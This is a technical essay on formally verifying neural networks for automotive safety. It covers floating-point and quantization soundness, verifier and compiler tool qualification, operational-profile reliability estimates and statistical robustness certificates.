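### When the verifier and the car add in different orders

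Some verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds contain the exact real-number output, a property that *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls theoretical soundness. The paper shows that this does not guarantee practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain whatever the deployed program outputs.

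A verifier that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 as exactly 1, so both of its bounds are 1. A car that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because its result is already exact and the difference comes from rounding in the car.

Szász and colleagues then altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depends on the precision or order of its additions. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had the higher accuracy when it processed ten images at once and the lower when it processed them singly. This matters for testing because developers often run tests in large batches, while a car may process each frame as it arrives.

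The researchers ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. Every configuration detected the fault in the easiest network, and four detected it in a harder one, which the researchers attribute to luck. None detected it in the hardest network or in the precision-sensitive one. The precision-sensitive network failed in practice as soon as it ran at the wrong precision, but the hardest network never failed in the eight environments the researchers tried, so the danger from its fault remains theoretical.

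Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. The risk is greater when a car maker buys a detector from a supplier and accepts it based on a proof, since someone could have altered the network deliberately.

Szász and colleagues describe conditions under which existing methods would work, though they offer no practically sound verifier. If the car's computer always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier that follows this order with the same precision and rounding rules produces bounds that hold in the car. Finding the worst case over all possible orders probably takes too much computation. A fixed order of operations would therefore be a requirement on an automotive team's inference code, and engineers could check it by conventional means.

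### Robustness at six to ten bits

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner measured how often proofs still hold after quantization. They quantized an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons to between six and ten bits. They checked the original network with Reluplex, which treats it as a real-number formula, and the quantized versions with a solver that models every bit. The checks allowed each pixel's brightness to change by one or two levels.

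For 244 images they had an answer for every version, and Reluplex had found the original network robust for 223 of these. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Bits | Proofs that fail for the quantized network (of 223) | Accuracy on the 244 images | Median time for an exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 73.4% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 16 | 91.8% | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 7 | 92.2% | 3.7 hours |
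| 9 | 1 | 94.3% | 5.6 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 95.5% | 9 hours |

An accuracy test would have clearly exposed the problem with the 6-bit network, which misclassified a quarter of the undisturbed images. The 8-bit result is more troubling because 7 of 223 proofs (3%) did not hold for the network that would run on the chip, although its accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points below the original's.

Using more bits does not always make a quantized network more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues found images for which the 7-bit network was robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not. Rounding can cause this. In their example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. If a car brakes when a score is at least 0.3, a score of 5/16 makes it brake with one or three digits but not with two. A proof for one format therefore cannot replace a proof for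 another, even if the other format is more precise.

Another network in the study predicts students' marks. Its average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every bit width, but the largest possible difference between the marks predicted for two students who differ only in gender grew from 15 points at ten bits to 22 at six. The worst case, which a safety requirement usually limits, can therefore get worse even when the average error changes little.

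### Proving the integer network directly

For integer sums, quantization also removes the problem that Szász and colleagues identified, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available register. Chips commonly use 32-bit registers for these sums. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives 2k + log₂(n) + 1 as the number of bits needed to add n products of k-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a 32-bit register is therefore safe for up to 32,768 products.

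Quantization makes a network harder to verify. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but after quantization to eight bits it becomes a staircase with up to 256 flat steps, and methods designed for straight lines work badly on it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying ReLU networks over real numbers. However, their result uses a language for output properties that is more expressive than ordinary robustness requires, so it does not show that proving robustness is this hard.

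The three researchers also made exact checking much faster. Before starting the solver, their program computes interval bounds for every neuron and uses them to remove cases that can't occur. On a 6-bit digit classifier with about 53,000 parameters, they solved all 99 problems at radius 1 and 54 of 97 at radius 4. The best earlier set-up solved 92 at radius 1 and one at radius 4. Most of the gain depends on the interval bounds, since the number of problems solved across all radii fell from 318 to 107 without them.

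These experiments date from 2020, and the network is tiny compared with those used in cars. The competition's traffic sign classifiers, which are binarized, the most extreme form of quantization, are still difficult to verify.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A developer can instead keep the proof about the original network f and bound how far the quantized network q departs from it:

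|q(x) − f(x)| < δ for every x ∈ X

If δ is no larger than the proof's margin, the property carries over. On the braking network with steps of 0.05, δ can be set just above 0.05, which is within the margin of 0.1. In a classifier, the scores of two classes can move towards each other, so the margin must be at least the sum of their errors.

Computing each network's output range and subtracting can give a bound too large to be useful, because it doesn't account for both networks receiving the same reading. For the braking network, the original score lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the rounded score between 0.65 and 0.95, so subtracting gives a difference of up to 0.25. QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, gets a bound much closer to the true 0.05 by tracking the difference through the two networks layer by layer.

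They tested it on five digit classifiers, with 150 combinations of image and error limit for each. At eight bits, its fast first stage proved 485 of the 750 limits, compared with 65 for the subtraction method. At four bits, it proved 174. For the largest network, with about four million parameters, it proved only 27 of 150 at eight bits and took over four and a half minutes per problem. Some of the unproved limits may be false. This network's accuracy stayed at 98% after quantization to eight bits, so an accuracy test would not have shown whether these limits hold.

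Zhang and colleagues also tested a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Its inputs are physical quantities, as in the cruise control benchmark. At eight bits, the first stage proved 24 of 25 limits for the smallest neighbourhoods but only five of 25 for the largest.

When the first stage fails, QEBVerif passes an exact formulation to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. MIPVerify also uses Gurobi, so a developer who relies on this second stage has to consider rounding in the solver as well. QEBVerif bounds only the score of the predicted class, but a robustness proof needs such a bound for the competing classes too.

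### What a model file means

Most of the tools in the competition read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no precise mathematical definition of what each network in the format computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX meant for safety-related uses, but it had not announced a release date when the paper was written.

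Developers use the VNN-LIB language to state the property to prove about an ONNX file. Its first version cannot specify whether the numbers are real or floating-point, so a verifier could check the property over real numbers when the developer meant 32-bit floats. Version 2.0 requires a number type for every input and output. A developer who wants an ordinary real-number proof must declare the type "real", and so acknowledges that the result may not hold for the program that runs. An assessor can then see from the query which claim the verifier was supposed to prove.

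The order of additions depends on the definition of the ONNX operations, not on the type alone. Version 2.0 deliberately leaves that definition to a separate, replaceable description for each ONNX version. Roy and colleagues therefore emphasize recording the ONNX version with every verification result, which developers sometimes neglect to do.

Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, so developers can state properties about an original network and its quantized version together. But it does not convert between number types, so a developer can't subtract an integer score from a 32-bit one unless the quantized network first converts its output back.

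Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a theorem prover, to check that it is consistent. Other researchers could build on this to prove that a particular verifier interprets queries correctly. Even then, the proof would apply to the ONNX file, not to the compiled code that runs in the car.

### Verifiers and compilers as tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools. Engineers assess whether a tool malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to notice the malfunction. These assessments determine the tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The team must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, for example by validating it against its requirements.

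Verifiers sometimes report false proofs, and a team that omits tests because of one can miss an error. Szász and colleagues ran their ten set-ups on a network that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021 to provoke numerical errors in verifiers. Three set-ups reported false proofs, five handled the network correctly and two gave no result. The vulnerable verifiers all use some form of numerical optimization.

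Networks with planted faults make good tests for a verifier because the correct answer is known in advance, unlike in most of the competition's problems. But passing some of these tests is weak evidence that a verifier will pass the rest. DeepPoly, a verifier that only propagates bounds, passed three of the five tests that Szász and colleagues report and failed two.

Checkable proofs would provide stronger evidence. Instead of only reporting that a property holds, the verifier would also output the steps, and a much smaller program would check them. For the braking network, four lines are enough:

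y = h₁ + h₂

h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂

h₂ ≥ x₂ − 0.2

x₁ ≥ 0.9

The second and third lines hold because a ReLU never returns less than its input. Adding the lines gives y ≥ 0.7. A checker can do this in exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors, and the result does not depend on how the verifier found the steps. The team would detect a false proof with such a checker, which is an argument for placing the verifier at TCL1. They would then need confidence in the checker instead, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify as ordinary code. For a large network, branch-and-bound may split the problem into a huge number of pieces, each with its own list of steps, so checking could take a long time. A checked proof over real numbers also does not cover rounding errors when the network runs in the car.

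Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 is devoted to tools. The August 2024 draft separates confidence in AI development frameworks from confidence in tools that support the AI safety life cycle. PyTorch is a framework, while a verifier seems to be a supporting tool. A neural network compiler might fit either category, so a team should decide early how to classify it.

The compiler can introduce an error directly into the car's software, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as the verifier. A common check is to run the original model and the compiled program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This finds gross errors but covers only the inputs tried. Qualifying the compiler preserves a certificate only if the compiler's specification limits the numerical difference between the two outputs for every input in the certified neighbourhood. For the braking network, it would be enough to guarantee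 that compilation changes no score by more than 0.05. Guaranteeing that accuracy on a test set falls by less than 0.1% would be too weak, because the few inputs classified differently after compilation might be ones for which the car has to brake.

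## From proofs about single images to claims about the operational design domain

A certificate that remains valid after quantization and compilation still covers only inputs close to a single image, whereas a safety goal applies to every drive within the ODD. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) accept local robustness as evidence for low-level claims but find it insufficient on its own to justify claims about the safety of a whole system.

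### What a certificate leaves out

Local robustness means that a network's label stays the same under small changes to the input, even if the label is wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, point out that a classifier that labels every input "dogs" is perfectly robust but completely unreliable. They therefore count robustness only if the label is correct, a property called astuteness.

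A certificate also covers small changes to a known image and not new scenes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number may change by up to 2/255 in either direction, it can move within an interval of length 4/255, or less if it lies near 0 or 1. The certified neighbourhood therefore fills at most

(4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³

of the space of all possible images. No number of test images could make up for this.

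The probability that a car meets an image inside a certified neighbourhood can be very small. This probability is usually proposed as a better measure than volume, because real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Suppose a camera photographs the same scene twice, and sensor noise keeps each of the image's 3,072 numbers within 2/255 of its first value 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stay within the limit is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about one in 26 trillion. The second photograph almost certainly lies outside the neighbourhood of the first, even though the scene has not changed. The network may well classify both correctly, but the certificate does not prove that it classifies the second correctly.

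A certificate also covers only one frame. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in one frame loses about half a metre of braking distance. If it fails to detect the person for a full second, it loses 14 m.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Zhao and colleagues weight failures by the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each. One is p, the probability that the next input falls in the cell, and the other is f, the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

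λ = Σ p · f

where the sum runs over all cells. Real cells would be tiny, but three large ones with invented figures are enough to show how the sum behaves:

| Cell | p | f | p · f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Dusk | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0068 |

If a verifier proves that the network never fails in clear daylight, the total falls only to 0.0059. Halving the failure rate at dusk, which requires no proof, lowers the total to 0.0043. Certifying the network on ordinary daylight images therefore removes little of the risk.

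The same reasoning applies to the search for errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, look for slightly altered inputs that the network gets wrong and that are relatively likely to occur in use. They warn that testing that ignores the operational profile is likely to waste effort on inputs the system will hardly ever meet.

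The sum treats all errors alike, although reading a stop sign as a parking sign is more dangerous than the reverse. Dong, Huang and colleagues, who extended the cell model, say in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that only safety-related misclassifications should count. They derive the tolerable rate from a hazard analysis and fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine to make the whole system fail.

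### Cell size and true labels

To estimate f, an analyst needs to know the true label throughout a cell. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that images with different labels in common datasets are at least a distance 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times the radius used in robustness studies. They estimate r from the existing data and assume that everything in a cell with a radius smaller than r has the same true label.

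Road images can violate this assumption in safety-critical cases, such as when a pedestrian is hard to see. Suppose a person in dark clothes at dusk differs from the background by at most six brightness levels out of 255. An image of the same road without the person is then at most six levels away in the ℓ∞ norm, so r can be at most three levels. In daylight, with a difference of 100 levels, r could be as large as 50. With a cell size chosen from daylight images, dusk images with and without a pedestrian could therefore fall in the same cell.

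Zhao and colleagues label each cell using the labelled images it contains, and cautiously set f to 1 if those labels disagree. Most cells contain no images. For these, the analyst runs the network on random samples from the cell and takes the majority answer as the true label, so the network is judged against its own answers. If it misses every pedestrian in such a cell, "no pedestrian" becomes the true label and f becomes 0. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails where the network performs very badly.

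They also assume that the dataset follows the operational profile. Developers often collect training data in balanced proportions instead, so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones. An analyst then has to build a separate dataset that reflects actual use. This dataset needs no labels, which makes it easier to build.

### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tried the model on a two-dimensional challenge problem from Siemens Mobility and on two image datasets. The unweighted average in the table treats all examined cells as equally likely:

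| Dataset | Test error | Unweighted average of f | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the image datasets, λ exceeds the test error because it also includes errors on disturbed versions of the images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 8.5% of the test photographs, but an estimated 23% of inputs when disturbed versions are included. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this weakness.

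In the Siemens result, the test error is instead almost four times as high as λ. This is suspicious because both estimate the same probability if the data follow the operational profile, as the model assumes. The test error far exceeds even the published 97.5% upper confidence bound on λ, which is also 0.49%. The vote in empty cells is a likely cause, since it hides errors that a labelled test set reveals. The paper's formula gives the published bound only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the formula gives a bound of 0.88%.

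Computing time limits how many cells an analyst can examine. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells and examined the 23,000 most probable ones. At nearly seven seconds per cell, the examination takes about 43 hours on one machine. For the remaining cells, they suggest assuming an f of 1 or an average from the cells already examined. If the examined cells hold 99% of the probability, the cautious choice of 1 adds one percentage point to λ.

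Dong and colleagues instead examine a random sample of neighbourhoods around existing images and weight each result by its estimated probability in use. The method, as they describe it, seems to count common conditions twice. If the images already follow the operational profile, about 90% of the sampled neighbourhoods in the three-cell example come from daylight, and the weighting then increases daylight's share again. With cells of equal size, the result would be about 0.0012 instead of 0.0068. A plain average over the sampled neighbourhoods would avoid the problem.

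In their trial closest to driving, Dong and colleagues used a small ground robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. Training the detector for robustness cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They conclude that such training can make a network less reliable overall if it reduces accuracy too much. They model only whether the label is right, and leave the object's position, the timing of the detection and tracking over several frames to future work.

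### Where a proof enters the calculation

In these experiments, the researchers estimated f by sampling. They prefer a probability to a proof because every practical application accepts some risk, and the share of inputs that fail is more informative than a yes or no. But they also allow an analyst to use a verifier. If the proved neighbourhood is smaller than the cell, f can be set to the share of the cell that the proof leaves uncovered. (Both papers print the covered share, which must be a slip.)

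For images, almost no partial proof improves the estimate under this rule. In a cell with 3,072 dimensions, a proof that reaches half the cell's radius covers 0.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of the cell, so f is practically 1. Even a proof that reaches 99% of the radius covers only one part in 26 trillion of the cell.

The 2020 framework uses proofs as prior evidence in Bayesian inference, which updates a degree of belief as data come in. In its example, the network has a single input that can lie anywhere on a line, and each proof covers a segment around a known point. If the proofs leave a share ε of the line uncovered and every point is equally likely, the network's error rate is at most ε. The verifier may contain a bug, or a point in a covered segment may have a different true label from the known point, so assessors assign the bound a confidence θ instead of treating it as certain. Zhao and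 colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to determine θ rigorously.

The team then adds operating experience through conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst uses the worst prior distribution compatible with the bound, rather than having to choose a complete one. Suppose θ is 90% and ε is one in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability falls on a network that always fails, so the expected failure probability is about 10%. Running 1,000 independent inputs without a failure rules out such a network and lowers the worst-case expectation to about 0.014%, a figure that neither the proofs nor the inputs would justify alone.

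This approach could work for a network with few inputs, such as one for adaptive cruise control, if proofs cover nearly all of its input space. For a camera network, proofs leave almost all of the input space uncovered, so the bound adds nothing to the prior. The analyst would have to measure coverage by the operational profile instead, but coverage would still be low because few road images fall inside the neighbourhoods that verifiers can certify.

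### The stop sign detector over a whole approach

Hawkins's requirement SR1, derived from a tolerable number of missed signs, asks for detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 m. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a sign is in range for about 5.3 seconds, or 160 frames at 30 frames per second. Clustered misses can still meet the 95% average, and their effect depends on when they occur:

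| Missed frames | Frames detected over all signs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 frames of every approach | 95% | The car stops for every sign if its software bridges short gaps |
| The first 80 frames of one approach in ten | 95% | The car may brake too late at one sign in ten |
| All 160 frames of one approach in twenty | 95% | The car ignores one sign in twenty |

If the network misses the sign in the first 80 frames, it detects the sign at a distance of 40 m. A car that then takes one second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s² on a bad road passes the sign at 31 km/h.

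The cell model assumes that successive inputs are independent, so it cannot capture this clustering. A safety case should therefore count approaches rather than frames. About 300 independent approaches without a missed sign support a miss rate below 1% per approach with 95% confidence. Those approaches contain 48,000 frames, and an analyst who treated the frames as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.006% per frame.

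Proofs can contribute to such a count. The car in the example needs 52.5 m to respond and stop, so it has to recognize the sign within the first 55 frames. If the detector is small enough to verify, a team could record an approach and try to prove, for each of these frames, that the detector finds the sign at every haze level up to a limit. If enough of the proofs succeed, the detector provably recognizes the sign in time on that approach at any modelled haze level. Doing this for 300 approaches would take 16,500 proofs, or about 19 days on one machine at 100 seconds per proof. Extending the result to the ODD still requires statistical inference, so the recorded approaches have to represent the signs, roads and weather that the car will meet.

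### A statistical guarantee with a monitor

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider a guarantee that failures never happen infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They aim for a statistical guarantee:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

This means that the network's error rate in operation is at most ε, with a confidence of more than 1 − δ.

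They doubt that a network can achieve this alone, so they add a runtime monitor. Like the monitor for Audi's lane network, it compares new values with recorded ones, but developers also group the recorded values into boxes and mark each box good or bad according to the network's decisions there. The monitor accepts a decision that falls in a good box and rejects one in a bad box. A monitor that rejected everything would make any network safe in this sense, but the car would always depend on a fallback.

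The guarantee limits both the error rate inside each box and how often the monitor wrongly judges whether an input belongs to the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematical combination of these two limits to future work, so the full guarantee is still a proposal.

The approach would also need a lot of data. One suggested method is Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. To limit the error rate in one box to 1% with 95% confidence, it requires about 15,000 recorded inputs, even if the network got all of them right. An exact calculation for an error-free sample needs only about 300. With 1,000 boxes at 95% confidence each, up to 50 of the limits could be wrong on average, so each box would need a much higher confidence.

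An average error rate is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the car. Otherwise, Bensalem and colleagues recommend making a claim about the current input instead. Heavy rain, for example, can both hide a stop sign and lengthen braking distance, so an average over all weather would understate the danger.

They favour this probabilistic view for complex AI systems over a binary one, in which engineers establish a definite boundary within which the system is safe. Because Part 6 of ISO 26262 grades methods rather than error rates, a team with a probabilistic guarantee still has to justify including it in the safety case.

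### Certificates for every input

Global robustness does not depend on particular test images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the same network. In a common form, any two inputs at most ε apart must give outputs at most δ apart. On the small braking network from the first section, changing both readings by up to 0.1 never changes the score by more than 0.2, wherever the readings start. The car therefore still brakes after any such change if the score was at least 0.8 beforehand.

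A classifier cannot be robust to small changes at every input, because two almost identical inputs on either side of a class boundary get different labels. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) therefore verifies robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, much like the restriction to scores above 0.8 in the braking example. Earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most tens of neurons, whereas tools for local robustness could handle thousands. The paper reports that its method performs better, but verifying a camera network is a far larger problem.

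Developers can also design a network so that a certified radius is quick to calculate for any input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs. They limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change. For the braking network, this constant is 2. At a score of 0.8, the margin above the braking threshold is 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.2/2 = 0.1. This is smaller than the true radius at the readings (1.0, 0.5), which is 0.2, but calculating it takes only one division. A car could calculate such a radius for every camera frame, and nobody would have to argue that the certified images resemble the road, although the network's label for a frame could still be wrong.

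The program that calculates the radius needs verification too. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that attackers can exploit earlier, unverified programs that are unsound in certain circumstances. Some of these programs rely on approximations that do not guarantee a correct bound. The researchers wrote and verified their own program in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs.

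### Certificates for a distribution

Some recent methods are designed to give a guarantee over the distribution of inputs instead of one for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces computationally intensive certificates with a substitute that needs little computation and is calibrated on a small sample from the conditions of use. It aims to keep the share of inputs for which certification fails below a chosen limit, such as 5%. In one of its experiments, the conventional method needs 2,000 random samples for each image, so the substitute can greatly reduce computation.

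But the guarantee is an average over all inputs. In the three-cell example, only 1% of inputs are dusk images, so the certificates could fail for every one of them without exceeding the 5% limit. An automotive team would need a separate limit, and enough data, for each dangerous condition.

A team with ordinary certificates can also calculate what they imply for new images. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a formula whose statistical part does not depend on the type of network. If s of m randomly drawn examples have a proof that the network answers correctly throughout a neighbourhood, then with confidence 1 − ψ the probability of a correct answer on a new example with a random disturbance from that neighbourhood is at least

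s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))

For Team A's 98 certificates from 100 images, the formula gives a lower bound of only 84% at 95% confidence. With 9,800 certificates from 10,000 images, the bound would be 96.6%. The formula assumes that the images are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Team A's short-range daylight images did not meet this assumption.

Choosing the best of several networks can also invalidate the calculation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies far more than accuracy between training runs with different random seeds. A network with above-average certified robustness on one test set may lose that advantage on another. The images used for the final figure should therefore play no part in selecting the network.

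Distributionally robust methods allow the conditions of use to differ from the sample. They bound the average loss, a measure of error, for every distribution within a set distance of the sample's distribution. This distance is often the average amount inputs must change to turn one distribution into the other. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves bounds whose probability of failing shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives tighter worst-case bounds and names the effect of high dimensionality as an open problem.

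That problem is severe for cameras. If a car moves to a region where the share of dusk images rises from 1% to 31%, the bound has to allow for 30% of images changing from day to dusk. If dusk lowers each pixel by 80 brightness levels, the average change over all images is 24 levels. Allowing for that average change also allows for a distribution in which every image carries the most harmful disturbance of 24 levels, so the worst-case bound would probably be too pessimistic to use.
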